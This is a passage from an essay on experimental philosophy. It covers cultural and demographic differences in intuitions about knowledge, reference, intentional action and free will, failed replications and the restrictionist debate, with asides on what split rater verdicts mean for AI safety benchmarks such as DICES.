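Most Western and most East Asian students denied that Charles knows the temperature in the Truetemp case, so a benchmark that used majority labels would give the item the same label in both groups, even though 32% of Western students and 12% of East Asian students dissented. In the Buick case, the majorities were on opposite sides, so the label would depend on which group judged the item.

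If the percentages in the table were exact, no mixture of Western and East Asian evaluators could change the majority label in Charles's case. In the Buick case, the label would change from "only believes" to "really knows" once East Asian evaluators made up more than about 79% of the panel. If they made up between 50% and 79%, the majority label would still be "only believes", even though East Asian evaluators usually say "really knows".

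Showing that the majority view differs between two populations takes more evidence than showing that their judgements differ at all. The Buick data gave fairly good grounds at the time for thinking that the two groups of students differed. But only 13 of the 23 East Asian students disagreed with the philosophers, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 35% to 77%. The data were therefore compatible with about two thirds of East Asian students agreeing with the philosophers.

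Weinberg and colleagues considered the objection that differences of 20 or 30 percentage points are too small to interest philosophers, particularly when most people in every group give the same answer. They replied that psychologists treat differences of this size as important. They also argued that the groups were sensitive to different features of a case, with East Asian students caring more about the community and Western students more about the individual, so a modest difference on one case might predict a much larger one on another. The argument is reasonable in principle, since a group that is slightly stricter about one reply may be applying a standard that would lead it to reject many others. But it relies on the pattern across the Truetemp versions, and those samples were too small to support it.

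The size of the minority can matter even when two populations have the same majority judgement. Suppose 10% of one population and 40% of another reject a reply about grief. The majority label is "acceptable" for both, so a developer who wants to know how many users the reply would trouble needs both percentages.

### Which differences survived

Other researchers repeated the 2001 experiments and mostly did not find the differences. Mortensen and Nagel cite several studies of Gettier cases that found no statistically significant differences between cultures, including Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan's 2015 replication of the Buick case. Hamid Seyedsayamdost's 2015 replication also covered the other stories about knowledge, including the Truetemp cases. He tested them in classrooms and online and found no significant cultural difference on any of them.

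Kim and Yuan's null result came from 140 participants. If 70 had belonged to each group, the study would have had more than a 90% chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one (26% against 57%), but only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 36%. The replications are therefore strong evidence against the original finding, but a smaller difference remains possible.

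In the largest test, Edouard Machery and 46 co-authors (2017) studied Gettier cases with 2,230 participants. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Knobe says that the majority tended to give the philosophers' answer across 23 countries. People more inclined to reflect were more likely to give it. This contradicts the claim that Gettier's verdict is specific to Western culture, though the size of the minority may still vary between countries.

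The findings about social class are no better supported, according to Mortensen and Nagel, who knew of no successful replication. They suggest that the less educated group may have answered hard items more randomly because the researchers questioned the two classes differently. The nicotine result fits this explanation, since 12 out of 24 is what guessing would produce. But the same people cannot have guessed on every item, because almost nobody in the street sample said that Dave knew how the coin would land.

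Several claims about gender and age also failed to replicate. Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich had reported that men and women differ on several famous thought experiments. They had asked other researchers to send them any gender differences they had found, and Mortensen and Nagel point out that about 5% of studies will show a significant difference by chance even if none exists. Without knowing how many studies found no difference, a reader cannot tell whether the reported differences are more than chance would produce. Seyedsayamdost repeated seven of the comparisons, including all four that Buckwalter and Stich had run themselves, and found no significant gender difference in any. David Colaço and colleagues had reported that older people were less willing to attribute knowledge in one type of Gettier case, but John Turri and Knobe each tried to repeat this with more participants and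 could not.

Differences in judgements about names have proved more durable. In 2004 Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich tested stories based on the work of the American philosopher Saul Kripke. In Kripke's best-known example, the mathematician Kurt Gödel stole the theorem that made him famous from a man called Schmidt, who had proved it. Someone who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem then uses the name "Gödel". On a descriptive theory of names, the speaker is talking about Schmidt, because he fits the description, whereas on Kripke's causal theory the speaker is talking about the man who was given the name, because a chain of uses leads back to him.

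The study's 71 participants, Chinese and Western, read two Gödel stories and two stories of a type Kripke had modelled on the biblical Jonah, all in English. On the Gödel stories, the Chinese participants were substantially more likely to answer as the descriptive theory predicts, and the Western participants were more likely to agree with Kripke. The groups did not differ significantly on the Jonah stories.

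Critics doubted that the difference was real. Barry Lam gave Cantonese speakers similar but less ambiguous stories in their own language and found no difference from Western participants. Others objected that the question was ambiguous and that it measured people's theories about names instead of how they use them. Mortensen and Nagel concluded in 2014 that there was no solid evidence of a cultural difference.

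Later work has made that conclusion harder to maintain. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2021) lists 12 sets of results with cultural differences in judgements about reference. The list includes a reply to Lam with 185 participants and a three-stage Japanese project with 596, 221 and 583 participants. Stich and Machery co-wrote the 2004 paper, so they are not neutral, but other researchers ran several of these studies. They also accept that several results from the 2001 paper and from Buckwalter and Stich's paper did not replicate.

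### Minorities that recur across countries

A large minority can also appear in many countries. In 13 of the 25 samples in Rose and colleagues' Ship of Theseus survey, 30% to 40% of people disagreed with the majority and chose the boat made of old planks.

Samples can differ a little even if the populations do not. Stich and Machery put the number of participants at 2,426, or about 97 per sample. If 65% of people in every country favoured the repaired boat, about 17 of 25 samples of that size would fall between 60% and 70% by chance. Only 13 did, so the populations may differ slightly, though the gap is small enough to be chance too. Stich and Machery include the survey among those that report cultural differences. The survey can show both a recurring minority and cultural differences, because the minority's size can vary from place to place.

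Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) asked people in different cultures about a universe in which earlier events fully determine everything that happens. Knobe used data from 5,268 participants and found that about half said a person in this universe can have free will, and the other half denied it. The majority would reverse if a few per cent of people changed their answer, so it makes little sense here to call the majority correct and the minority mistaken.

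Opposite majorities in different countries could cancel each other out, so the pooled figure does not show that every country was evenly divided. Checking that would require the percentages for each country. Stich and Machery also list this study, with 4,170 participants in the analysis, among those that found cultural differences.

Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, proposes that the same tension between opposed intuitions recurs across populations. People everywhere would then disagree in their verdicts, even if the share on each side varied from country to country.

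### Thirty studies against a hundred

Knobe made his case for stability in a 2019 article, citing 30 studies by 91 researchers with 12,696 participants in total. Some found the same pattern of judgements in several cultures, some found adult patterns in young children, and some failed to replicate earlier reports of group differences. He thought this stability surprising because many of the patterns are odd ones that nobody would have predicted before the first experiment. He suggested that one possible explanation is that the capacities behind them are partly innate.

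Stich and Machery accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They answered with a table of 100 studies that each report some demographic difference, by 205 researchers in all, and noted that Knobe had cited only four of the papers in it. They put the total number of participants at over 40 million. Nearly all of these come from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash. The table lists 39.6 million for that project, but this is the number of decisions made on the website, and many visitors made several. Without that project and the two next largest, the total is about 93,000, still more than seven times Knobe's.

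Only 46 of the table's 100 lines name culture as a source of difference. Others concern personality, gender, working memory, sensitivity to disgust or how people think about love. Knobe responded in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that the studies with significant group differences also contain surprising similarities. On Daily Nous he added that he had never meant to deny the influence of personality or thinking style. This narrows the dispute but does not answer the cultural studies, which he agrees are the right ones to examine.

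Some papers could be cited as evidence either for or against differences between populations. The table includes Kim and Yuan's replication, whose title begins "No cross-cultural differences", citing one of its footnotes. It also includes a study of 8,778 people by Konika Banerjee and colleagues because of a gender difference, although its title calls moral judgements robust across gender, education, politics and religion. A tally of papers that mention a difference cannot show whether the difference was the main result or a small departure from it.

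Neither list is a random sample of the research. Stich and Machery began theirs over "a couple of afternoons" and then asked colleagues for more examples of differences, so it leaves out studies that looked for a difference and found none. The same objection applies to Buckwalter and Stich's survey. But Stich and Machery aimed to show that Knobe's selection was unrepresentative, and 100 counterexamples do that fairly well. They also argue that replication failures are a poor guide to the field as a whole, because all the studies Knobe cites as failing to replicate came from two provocative papers, which attracted attention by challenging the use of intuitions in philosophy. As far as Stich and Machery know, nobody has tried to replicate the studies of culture and child development that Knobe cites on the other side.

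Rose and colleagues (2019) tested whether people become less willing to say that someone knows something when a mistake would be costly. Many philosophers had taken this effect for granted, but 3,530 participants in 19 countries showed almost no sign of it. Knobe counts this as agreement between cultures, while Stich and Machery count it as evidence that philosophers are an unusual population. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Knobe accepts that the gap between philosophers and everyone else is large in this case and says that only its significance is in dispute.

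Elsewhere, both sides can cite real results because they often measure different things. Knobe asks whether a pattern found in one population also appears in another, and Stich and Machery ask whether it is equally strong in both. The side-effect effect, which Knobe discovered, illustrates the difference. People tend to say that someone who was indifferent to a side effect brought it about intentionally if it was harmful, but not intentionally if it was helpful. Suppose researchers in two countries obtained these figures, with 100 participants for each story.

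| | Harmful effect called intentional | Helpful effect called intentional | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Country Q | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

The effect is statistically significant in both countries, so Knobe could count the study as evidence of stability. The difference between the two effects, 60 and 25 points, is also significant, so the study could go into Stich and Machery's table, which contains ten studies of group differences in this effect. For each story, the majority label would be the same in both countries, but the minority on the harmful story is 20% in country P and 40% in country Q.

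The dispute therefore leaves open how often the majority judgement changes from one population to another, which is the question that matters most to someone building a benchmark. Stich and Machery give no effect sizes in their table because the original papers do not always calculate them. Statistical significance cannot replace effect sizes, since in a large enough study a difference between 53.2% and 53.3% can be significant. A commenter on Daily Nous made this point and suggested that the threshold for a meaningful difference should depend on the subject. Two percentage points might matter more when deciding how to program a driverless car than in a dispute about the nature of knowledge.

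### Rater groups and AI outputs

In 2023, a team led by Lora Aroyo at Google released DICES, a dataset that was an early attempt to study how populations differ in judging the safety of AI outputs. One part contains 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated for safety by more than 100 people in the United States. The other contains 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people in the United States and India. The team published the individual ratings with details such as the raters' gender, age and ethnicity, so other researchers can compare groups instead of relying on one majority label.

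Even a panel of that size supports only rough comparisons on a single conversation. If 15% of one group and 30% of another would call a reply unsafe, researchers need about 120 raters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. A panel of 100 people split into four equal groups of 25 would reliably reveal only a much larger difference, such as 15% against a little over 50%. Testing many conversations separately raises the same problem as Buckwalter and Stich's survey. With 350 conversations and no real difference between two groups, up to about 17 comparisons would still be significant by chance.

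Averaging over all the conversations makes the results more precise, but it does not increase the number of raters. Ten raters who each judge 1,000 replies produce 10,000 verdicts, and one unusual rater can still create an apparent group difference. If nine of them reject 15% of the replies and the tenth rejects everything, the group's rejection rate is 23.5%. A rater as uniformly strict as psychiatrist C could have this effect on any small group. In an analysis that treats the 10,000 verdicts as independent, the difference between 15% and 23.5%, which comes entirely from one rater, would look like overwhelming evidence about the group.

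Averages can also hide real differences. Suppose a test has equal numbers of blunt medical answers and dark jokes. One group rejects 30% of the medical answers and 10% of the jokes, and another rejects 10% of the medical answers and 30% of the jokes. Both groups look equally strict because they reject 20% overall, but they object to different replies. The 2001 experiments looked for a similar effect in the Truetemp cases, a group difference that would shrink or reverse as the story changed. To test for such an effect here, researchers would need to compare the groups separately on the medical answers and the jokes, with enough raters in each group that one strict person could not produce the result.

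## Split verdicts as evidence about a shared concept

Suppose 100 people read Gettier's story about Smith and the coins. Seventy say that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The other 30 say that he does, and say so again a month later. The split is evidence for different things, depending on what a philosopher wants to find out. Stich and Tobia, in *Experimental Philosophy and the Philosophical Tradition*, describe three projects in which philosophers rely on verdicts like these.

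One project is to analyse a concept, such as what people mean by "knowledge". Here the verdicts are evidence about the minds of the people who gave them, so a split is not a serious problem. If the 30 dissenters have a slightly different concept, the philosopher only has to say whose concept she is describing.

Another project is to discover what knowledge or justice is, apart from anybody's concept of it. A philosopher who uses verdicts this way must assume they are probably true. But Smith cannot both know and not know the same thing, so either 30 or 70 of the 100 people are wrong. To side with the 70, the philosopher must explain why the other 30 were wrong.

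Philosophers also use concepts in principles about how we ought to act or what we ought to believe, such as the principle that people should assert only what they know. If the two groups have different concepts of knowledge, this principle allows Smith to tell his friends about the coins under one concept and forbids it under the other. The philosopher then has to choose a concept and defend the choice, and it is not obvious that a concept is better to use because 70 people support it.

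When evaluators split 70 to 30 over a chatbot's reply, their verdicts are direct evidence of what evaluators count as acceptable. They are weaker evidence of whether the reply would distress the reader, and they do not settle whether a company should send it.

### From verdicts to a concept

The analytic reading belongs to the first of these projects, the analysis of concepts, which the philosopher Frank Jackson influentially defended in 1998. He argued that serious metaphysics has to begin with what our ordinary talk, for example about the mind, commits us to. That means studying the concepts of ordinary speakers, or folk concepts, which he thought intuitions about cases reveal. As Sytsma and colleagues explain, Jackson regarded what people's intuitions are as an empirical question, but he thought philosophers could usually answer it by consulting their own intuitions or by trying a few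 cases on their students.

Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2007) named this reading the proper foundation view. It keeps Jackson's aim but requires better data. Wright (2009) explains in *The Mother-in-Law of Philosophy* that, on this view, experiments are an extra tool for analytic philosophers and not a threat to them.

Stich and Tobia quote the philosopher Alvin Goldman on why verdicts are evidence about a concept. If the content of my concept implies that it applies to some example, I will tend to judge that it applies when someone asks. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky reason in much the same way. Most speakers cannot state the grammar of their language, but they can hear that a sentence is wrong, and linguists infer the grammar from such reactions. Goldman accepts that intuitions can be mistaken. People can lose track of a detail in the story, or let a false theory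 about their own concept influence their answer. Philosophers have more theories of this kind than most people, which is a reason to ask non-philosophers.

Put together, these ideas give the following argument:

- Competent speakers share a concept, such as the concept of knowledge.
- Their verdicts on cases express this concept unless something interferes.
- Whatever interferes varies from person to person, so the errors scatter and do not all favour the same answer.
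- The predominant verdict in a well-run survey therefore shows what the concept covers.

A persistent minority could cast doubt on any of the premises. The dissenters may be making a systematic rather than random error. They may be using the word in another sense, in which case there is no single shared concept. Or everyone may share a concept with two parts, and each verdict expresses only one of them.

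### Mistakes that do not scatter

When people's errors are independent, a majority verdict is very good evidence about the concept they share. Suppose the shared concept of knowledge excludes Smith's case, and each of 100 people has an independent 30% chance of misjudging it. About 30 will give the wrong answer, but the chance that a majority will is less than one in ten thousand.

The slips have to be independent, though, and Jackson's informal fieldwork is weak on this point. If a lecturer asks for a show of hands, one student's mistake can influence another's. Sytsma and colleagues note that experimenters avoid this by giving out individual questionnaires.

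Questionnaires do not reveal a shared concept when many people independently make the same mistake. Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, borrows an example from Kripke about people who forget to carry when they add. Someone who does this with 57 and 68 gets 115. In a school where 70 of 100 children forget to carry, 115 is the majority answer, and testing another thousand children would only make it look more secure. The majority would not show that "plus" means something unusual in that school, because the children were trying to add and would accept the correction.

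Random errors also cannot explain why the same 30 people said twice that Smith knows. These people may still be mistaken, but their mistake must have a lasting cause, such as a habit of reading "knows" as "is sure". Researchers who want to call them mistaken have to find that cause.

Misunderstanding is one cause of split verdicts that is easy to check for. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias, in *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*, point out that experimenters routinely ask comprehension questions and exclude anyone who gets them wrong. One of Nahmias's online studies of free will, with over 600 participants, included one such question before the main questions and another after them.

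If guessing produced the whole minority in Smith's case, the 30 dissenters would imply about 60 guessers, since guessers pick each answer about half the time. Only the other 40 people would have answered from their concept. Two yes/no comprehension questions would remove three quarters of the guessers, leaving 15 guessers and those 40 people, and dissent would fall from 30% to about 14%. If it stays near 30%, guessing does not explain the minority.

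Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also argue that a statistically significant result makes it very unlikely that most participants were confused, unless they were all confused in the same direction. This is a fair defence of the majority's answer, except when people share an error, as the children who forget to carry do. But significance is not evidence of why the minority disagreed, because a split of 70 to 30 among 100 people differs significantly from an even split whether the 30 were daydreaming or had a different concept.

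### Two readings of "intentionally"

Knobe's side-effect effect provides the best-documented case of a minority reading a word differently from the majority. In the original experiment (2003), the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Another group read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the harm story, 82% said the chairman brought about the side effect intentionally. In the help story, 77% said he did not.

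Philosophers had assumed that whether an act is intentional depends only on the agent's state of mind, which is the same in both stories. Knobe and many others concluded that the ordinary concept of intentional action also has a moral element. They followed the analytic reading by inferring a feature of the shared concept from the majority's verdicts. But 18% dissented on the harm story and 23% on the help story.

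In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski published a replication that looked at each participant's answers to both stories. According to *Experimental philosophy and individual differences*, they found three groups of roughly equal size.

| Share of participants | Harm story | Help story |
|---|---|---|
| About a third | Intentional | Not intentional |
| About a third | Intentional | Intentional |
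| About a third | Not intentional | Not intentional |

About two thirds of the participants called the harm intentional, and about two thirds said the help was not, but only a third gave both majority answers. A philosopher who combined the two majority answers into a single concept of intentional action would be describing a pattern that most of the participants did not show.

Knobe's 2003 figures limit how large such a division could be. In his study, 82% of one group gave one answer and 77% of the other group gave the other. If the two groups were alike, at least 59% of people would give both answers. Nichols and Ulatowski's participants must therefore have been less one-sided on at least one of the stories. They may have noticed how similar the stories were and tried to be consistent, as participants who saw two versions of a free-will case may also have done.

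Nichols and Ulatowski also asked participants to explain their answers and grouped similar explanations. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias read the results as a sign that there may be two concepts of intentional action. One depends on the agent's motive. By that concept, the chairman neither harmed nor helped the environment intentionally, because he wanted only profit. The other depends on what the agent foresaw, and since the chairman knew what would happen, he did both intentionally. If this is right, neither consistent group made a mistake, and neither is more competent than the other.

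The explanation is attractive, but it does not account for the third of participants who answered as Knobe expected. They may have switched from foresight to motive between the stories, or they may have a single concept with a moral element, as Knobe proposed. Participants' own explanations are also somewhat doubtful, because people who justify an answer afterward do not always report what led them to it.

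Two groups with different concepts are also hard to distinguish from one population whose shared concept has two strands. Researchers could ask everyone whether the chairman knowingly harmed the environment and whether harming it was his aim. Nearly everyone would probably answer yes to the first question and no to the second. They could then ask whether "intentionally" fits in one sense but not in another. If most people in every group agreed, much as Dranseika's participants did when they answered "both" about the ships, the concept would have two strands, and the forced choice would only show which strand each person had put first. If the motive group insisted that foresight has nothing to do with acting intentionally, that would favour the view that there are two concepts.

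### When both sides can be right

Jackson had already met people who resist Gettier's verdict. Some of them, he wrote, had not understood the cases. Others were not confused, and we learn from them only that they apply the word "knowledge" to different cases from most of us. He thought it misguided to accuse them of error unless they also claimed that their concept was the same as ours.

Ernest Sosa, a philosopher who defends the use of intuitions, replied to the early cross-cultural surveys in a similar way. He pointed out that the surveys record how people respond to certain words. If the words are ambiguous, or people interpret them differently in context, conflicting answers need not reveal real disagreement. Wright discusses the objection under the heading "Linguistic versus Conceptual Divergence". If the original result of the Buick case had held up, a student who answered "really knows"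 and one who answered "only believes" could both have been right about Bob.

If the students meant different things by "knows", both verdicts can be right, but they are about different things, so neither can count against the other side's account of knowledge. This is a small loss for Jackson, who is analysing concepts, but a larger one for Sosa, whom Stich and Tobia quote as insisting that philosophers who argue about justice or rightness are not merely arguing about concepts. If "knowledge" refers to one thing for some speakers and another for the rest, someone who wants to know what knowledge is must say which of the two she is studying and why it deserves attention.

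Sosa's suggestion also needs evidence beyond the split itself. If a difference in verdicts were enough to show a difference in meaning, nobody could ever disagree about a case. One way to look for such evidence is to drop the disputed word and check whether people still disagree. People who disagree about whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" can agree that he foresaw the harm and did not aim at it. If they also agree about how much blame he deserves, they may disagree only about a word. But if only half of them want to punish him as severely as someone who poisons a river out of spite, their disagreement is real.

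The same test shows why evaluators' disputes over "acceptable" are often about more than the word. Two evaluators can agree on how to describe the reply to the grieving father, stop using the word "acceptable", and still disagree about whether anyone should send it to him.

### Quick answers and considered ones

Kauppinen rejects the premise that survey verdicts express concepts. He argues that when philosophers write "we would say that Smith does not know", they mean that people would say this if they were competent with the concept, judged in conditions that help to avoid mistakes, and were influenced only by the meaning of the words. They are not predicting how people will answer a questionnaire. He calls verdicts that meet these conditions *robust* intuitions. Surveys collect only *surface* intuitions, which may come from people who were in a hurry or have a weak grasp of the concept.

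One of his examples is a survey by Nichols about a psychopath called John, who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of the students surveyed said that John really understands that it is wrong. Nichols took this as evidence against a claim about the concept of moral judgement, namely that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it.

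Kauppinen would have kept talking to the students. He would ask them to imagine trying to persuade a friend that eating meat is wrong, and whether they have really convinced him if he feels no inclination to give it up. Students who say no have a conflict to resolve, and they might decide that John "understands" only in the sense that he knows what other people call wrong. Kauppinen admits that such conversations could steer the students toward an answer.

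Kauppinen also bases an argument on the minority's answers. If an answer reveals the respondent's concept, then the 85% and the 15% have different concepts of moral judgement and are talking past each other. He finds this absurd, because in most such cases people plainly disagree. If an answer does not reveal the respondent's concept, the survey was pointless. An experimenter could reply that the majority's answers reveal the shared concept and the minority's answers are errors. But minorities are sometimes more careful than majorities, and Kauppinen sees no reason to trust an answer merely because more people gave it.

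This argument is too quick, since an answer can be fallible evidence of a concept without fully revealing it. If errors are independent and less common than correct answers, the majority is probably right. This follows from how the errors are distributed, not from any special authority of large groups. But a persistent minority gives us reason to doubt that the errors are independent. Kauppinen's question of why we should discard the minority's answers is therefore easy to answer when dissent comes and goes, but much harder when the same people keep dissenting after careful thought.

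Nadelhoffer and Nahmias reply that experimenters can go beyond one-shot questionnaires and hold the conversations Kauppinen recommends, under controlled conditions and with many participants, and code the answers systematically. Nichols and Knobe had already taken a step in this direction by going back to people who had given apparently conflicting answers about free will and asking how they would resolve the conflict. Controlled conversations also guard against a weakness of private reflection, in which philosophers draw on remembered discussions that were mostly with colleagues and students.

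Experimenters can also test whether something other than meaning influences an answer. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the chairman's harm intentional because denying it would seem to excuse him. Alfred Mele thought that some participants wrongly assumed that people are to blame only for what they do intentionally, and he predicted that reminding them otherwise would correct their answers. Knobe and Nadelhoffer each tested Mele's prediction by first describing a drunk driver who kills someone. Nearly all the participants blamed the driver but denied that he had killed intentionally. They then judged stories like the chairman's much as earlier participants had, which counts against Mele's explanation.

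Competence is harder to test for, because researchers first have to decide what it requires. Kauppinen notes that Weinberg and colleagues used a control item, the coin case, to identify people who treat knowledge as a feeling of certainty. He thinks this was sensible, but it meant deciding beforehand that such people's answers do not reveal the concept that matters. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias propose that experimenters "go conditional". A philosopher states what competence requires, and the experimenter reports what people who meet that requirement say. This makes the assumption explicit but does not settle whose requirement is right. In the extreme case, a researcher who counts only people who agree with Gettier as competent will find no minority.

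Nadelhoffer and Nahmias concede that experimenters must explain why they favour the majority's answers. They say they are often testing claims about what most people think. The philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, writes that "almost all human beings" believe they are free in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for what they do. Experimenters can test this claim without assuming that people share a concept. Only the size of the minority matters for such a test, because 30% dissent would refute "almost all" but not "most".

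### What a majority licenses

If the 100 people who read about Smith are a random sample of English speakers and understood the question, then 70 verdicts against knowledge put the share in the population at roughly 60% to 79%. This is good evidence for the modest conclusion that most speakers deny that Smith knows, whatever the other 30 were thinking. But the conclusion applies only to this case. Nichols and Ulatowski's results show how easily most people can give a particular verdict in each of two cases without most people giving both verdicts.

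The claim that the concept of knowledge excludes Smith's case implies that the dissenters, by standards they themselves accept, should have answered as the majority did. More votes from other people cannot establish this, so the evidence has to come from the dissenters. Suppose researchers interview all 100 people and present everyone with the same considerations for and against. If 24 of the 30 dissenters change their verdict because they had taken "knows" to mean "is sure", and only two of the 70 in the majority change theirs, the split becomes 92 to 8. That is good evidence that most of the original minority shared the majority's concept and had misapplied it or misread the question. If hardly anyone changes their verdict, the researchers should claim only that most speakers use the word this way. If 45 of the 70 change theirs, the original majority was probably mistaken.

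The reasons people give matter as much as the numbers, because someone who changes sides but cannot say why may only be deferring to the interviewer. It would help if the interviewers did not know which answer the researchers favoured. The eight people who still disagree may be confused, or they may be the kind of speaker Jackson described, with a concept of their own. If they do have their own concept, "the concept of knowledge" means the one that the other 92 share.

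## Split verdicts as a reason to restrict intuitions

A philosopher who analyses concepts can allow the last few dissenters a concept of their own. A philosopher who wants to know what knowledge itself is cannot do this, because the majority and the minority cannot both be right about Smith. Restrictionists think that philosophers in this position rely on verdicts about cases more than they should. Their argument has four premises:

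- Philosophers use verdicts on cases as evidence for claims about the world, such as claims about what knowledge is.
- Some of these verdicts vary with features that have nothing to do with whether they are true, such as the order in which people read the cases.
- Nobody can reliably tell in advance which verdicts vary in this way.
- Philosophers should restrict their use of evidence with undetected faults of this kind until somebody has tested it.

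The conclusion is that philosophers should restrict their use of case verdicts until somebody has tested them.

To argue from variation in case verdicts to distrust of them, restrictionists also need the premise that nobody can tell which verdicts are faulty. Without it, the argument would also count against trusting our eyes, which sometimes mislead us. A straight stick looks bent in water, but we go on trusting our eyes because we know about this effect and can pull the stick out to check.

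*Who Needs Intuitions?* (Ichikawa 2013) illustrates this kind of criticism with a hypothetical discovery. If psychologists found that sitting in an armchair makes people worse at philosophy, philosophers would have a reason to doubt the conclusions they had reached in armchairs, one they could have learned only from experiments.

### Heterogeneity and instability

*Heterogeneity* is a difference in verdicts between people or groups, or a division within one group. *Instability* is a change in verdicts when the wording, order or framing of a case changes. Instability supports the restrictionist argument better, because a difference between groups might only show that they have different concepts. Horvath points out that different concepts are an implausible explanation for order effects. Researchers randomly assign the order in which participants read the cases, so any differences in concepts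 should be spread evenly across the orders.

The best-known example involves Charles, whose brain has been rewired without his knowledge so that his temperature estimates are always correct. The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised the original version of this Truetemp case in 1990 as an objection to reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief from a sufficiently reliable process. Reliabilism implies that Charles knows the temperature, but Lehrer thought that he doesn't.

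Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) asked people how far they agreed that Charles knows, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants first read about Karen, a chemistry professor who clearly knows that mixing two disinfectants makes a poisonous gas, because she read it in a leading journal. Others first read about Dave, a gambler whose "special feeling" about coin flips is right half the time. The story they read first apparently affected their judgment of Charles. His average rating was 2.4 after Karen's story, 2.8 when his own came first and 3.2 after Dave's.

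*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to replicate this pattern. A later team tested 1,626 participants and found average ratings of 3.47 after Karen's story, 3.61 for Charles's story alone and 3.53 after Dave's. The drop after Karen's story was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and Dave's story lowered the rating slightly instead of raising it.

The same team also repeated an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright (2010), who had asked for a yes or no answer. In one of her stories, Suzy sees the only real barn in an area full of film-set imitations. The table shows how many participants said that Charles knows.

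| Story read before Truetemp | Wright's participants | Replication (740 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 39% |
| Karen, who clearly knows | 40% | 41% |
| Dave, who clearly does not | 55% | 57% |
| Suzy and the imitation barns | 26% | 52% |

The team concluded that none of the 2008 predictions held up consistently across its three experiments, and that it is at best unclear whether verdicts on Truetemp are unstable. That is a fair judgement of the whole pattern, since Karen's story made almost no difference and Suzy's had the opposite effect from the one Wright's results suggested. But the gap between Karen and Dave was 15 points in Wright's experiment and 16 in the replication, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). Dave's story may well affect yes/no answers about Charles, even though it had no such effect on the five-point scale.

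The restrictionist argument requires only that some verdicts are unstable, so it could hold without the Truetemp case. How much it would then restrict depends on how common instability is. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers varied the situation and answers hardly changed. Knobe writes that he would have predicted a large effect in each.

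### How much to restrict

Alexander and Weinberg have described their conclusion in very different ways. *A Defense of Intuitions* (2008) quotes their claim that the research "challenges the suitability of intuitions to function in any evidentiary role". Elsewhere they say they want to remove only the most suspect intuitions.

Weinberg's later proposals are moderate, and he compares experiments with formal logic. Nobody expects philosophers to translate every argument into symbols, but someone who claims that a tricky conclusion follows from several nested statements has to show the proof. Similarly, a philosopher who relies heavily on a new case could present it in a few different orders to a reasonably varied group of people. She would need more careful tests if earlier research had found a specific problem, as it has with personality and free will. Under these rules, she could keep using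 cases that had passed such tests, but she could not claim that a new case refutes a theory merely because the verdict seems obvious to her and her colleagues.

Edouard Machery (2017) takes a much more radical position. He argues that the features that make cases useful to philosophers also make verdicts on them unreliable. Philosophical cases are often unusual, and they separate things that normally go together. In ordinary life, for example, a well-grounded belief that turns out true is rarely true by luck, but in Gettier's case it is. Machery concludes that philosophers should generally suspend judgement about such cases and give up questions they cannot answer without them, including what knowledge must be in every possible situation. He still allows research into people's concepts. A philosopher who accepted his view could report that most English speakers deny that Smith knows, but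 she could not use Smith's story to show that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

A restrictionist needs what Ichikawa describes as an inductive step to get from a few discredited cases to nearly all cases. Experiments have revealed several surprising influences on our judgements, so there are probably others that nobody has found. The step is reasonable if the tested cases resemble the untested ones. But experimenters tend to pick cases where they expect to find an effect, which makes those cases a poor sample, and Knobe's review suggests that even then they often find no effect.

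### The argument from personality

Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely base a restrictionist argument on personality. Philosophers use intuitions as evidence, and some of those intuitions vary systematically with personality, so a philosopher's views depend partly on her personality. Extraverts, for instance, are somewhat more likely than introverts to think that free will is compatible with determinism. Feltz and Cokely consider extraversion as irrelevant to the truth about free will as it is to the number of Jupiter's moons.

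They apply the argument mainly to attempts to discover what something like free will is, independently of what anyone thinks about it. Philosophers can still analyse concepts, because extraverts and introverts may have different ones. If so, nobody could claim to be analysing *the* concept of free will.

Some moral claims are also exempt. According to a theory by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, someone who says it is wrong to eat one's dead relatives speaks truly only if she is disposed to disapprove of it. If personality affects what people disapprove of, it is relevant to whether such a claim is true, but not to whether Prinz's theory is true. Feltz and Cokely also know of no evidence linking personality to intuitions about knowledge, so their argument does not currently apply to Gettier's case or to Truetemp.

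Even for free will, the argument shows less than Feltz and Cokely suggest. They think many projects of the kind they criticise should not continue in their current form, but personality can influence a view too slightly to matter much in practice. The link with extraversion is weak, and the data are consistent with no link for plain questions about whether free will is compatible with determinism, which are the closest to what philosophers ask. Feltz and Cokely's broader conclusion depends on their expectation that researchers will find more influences of this kind.

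### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions

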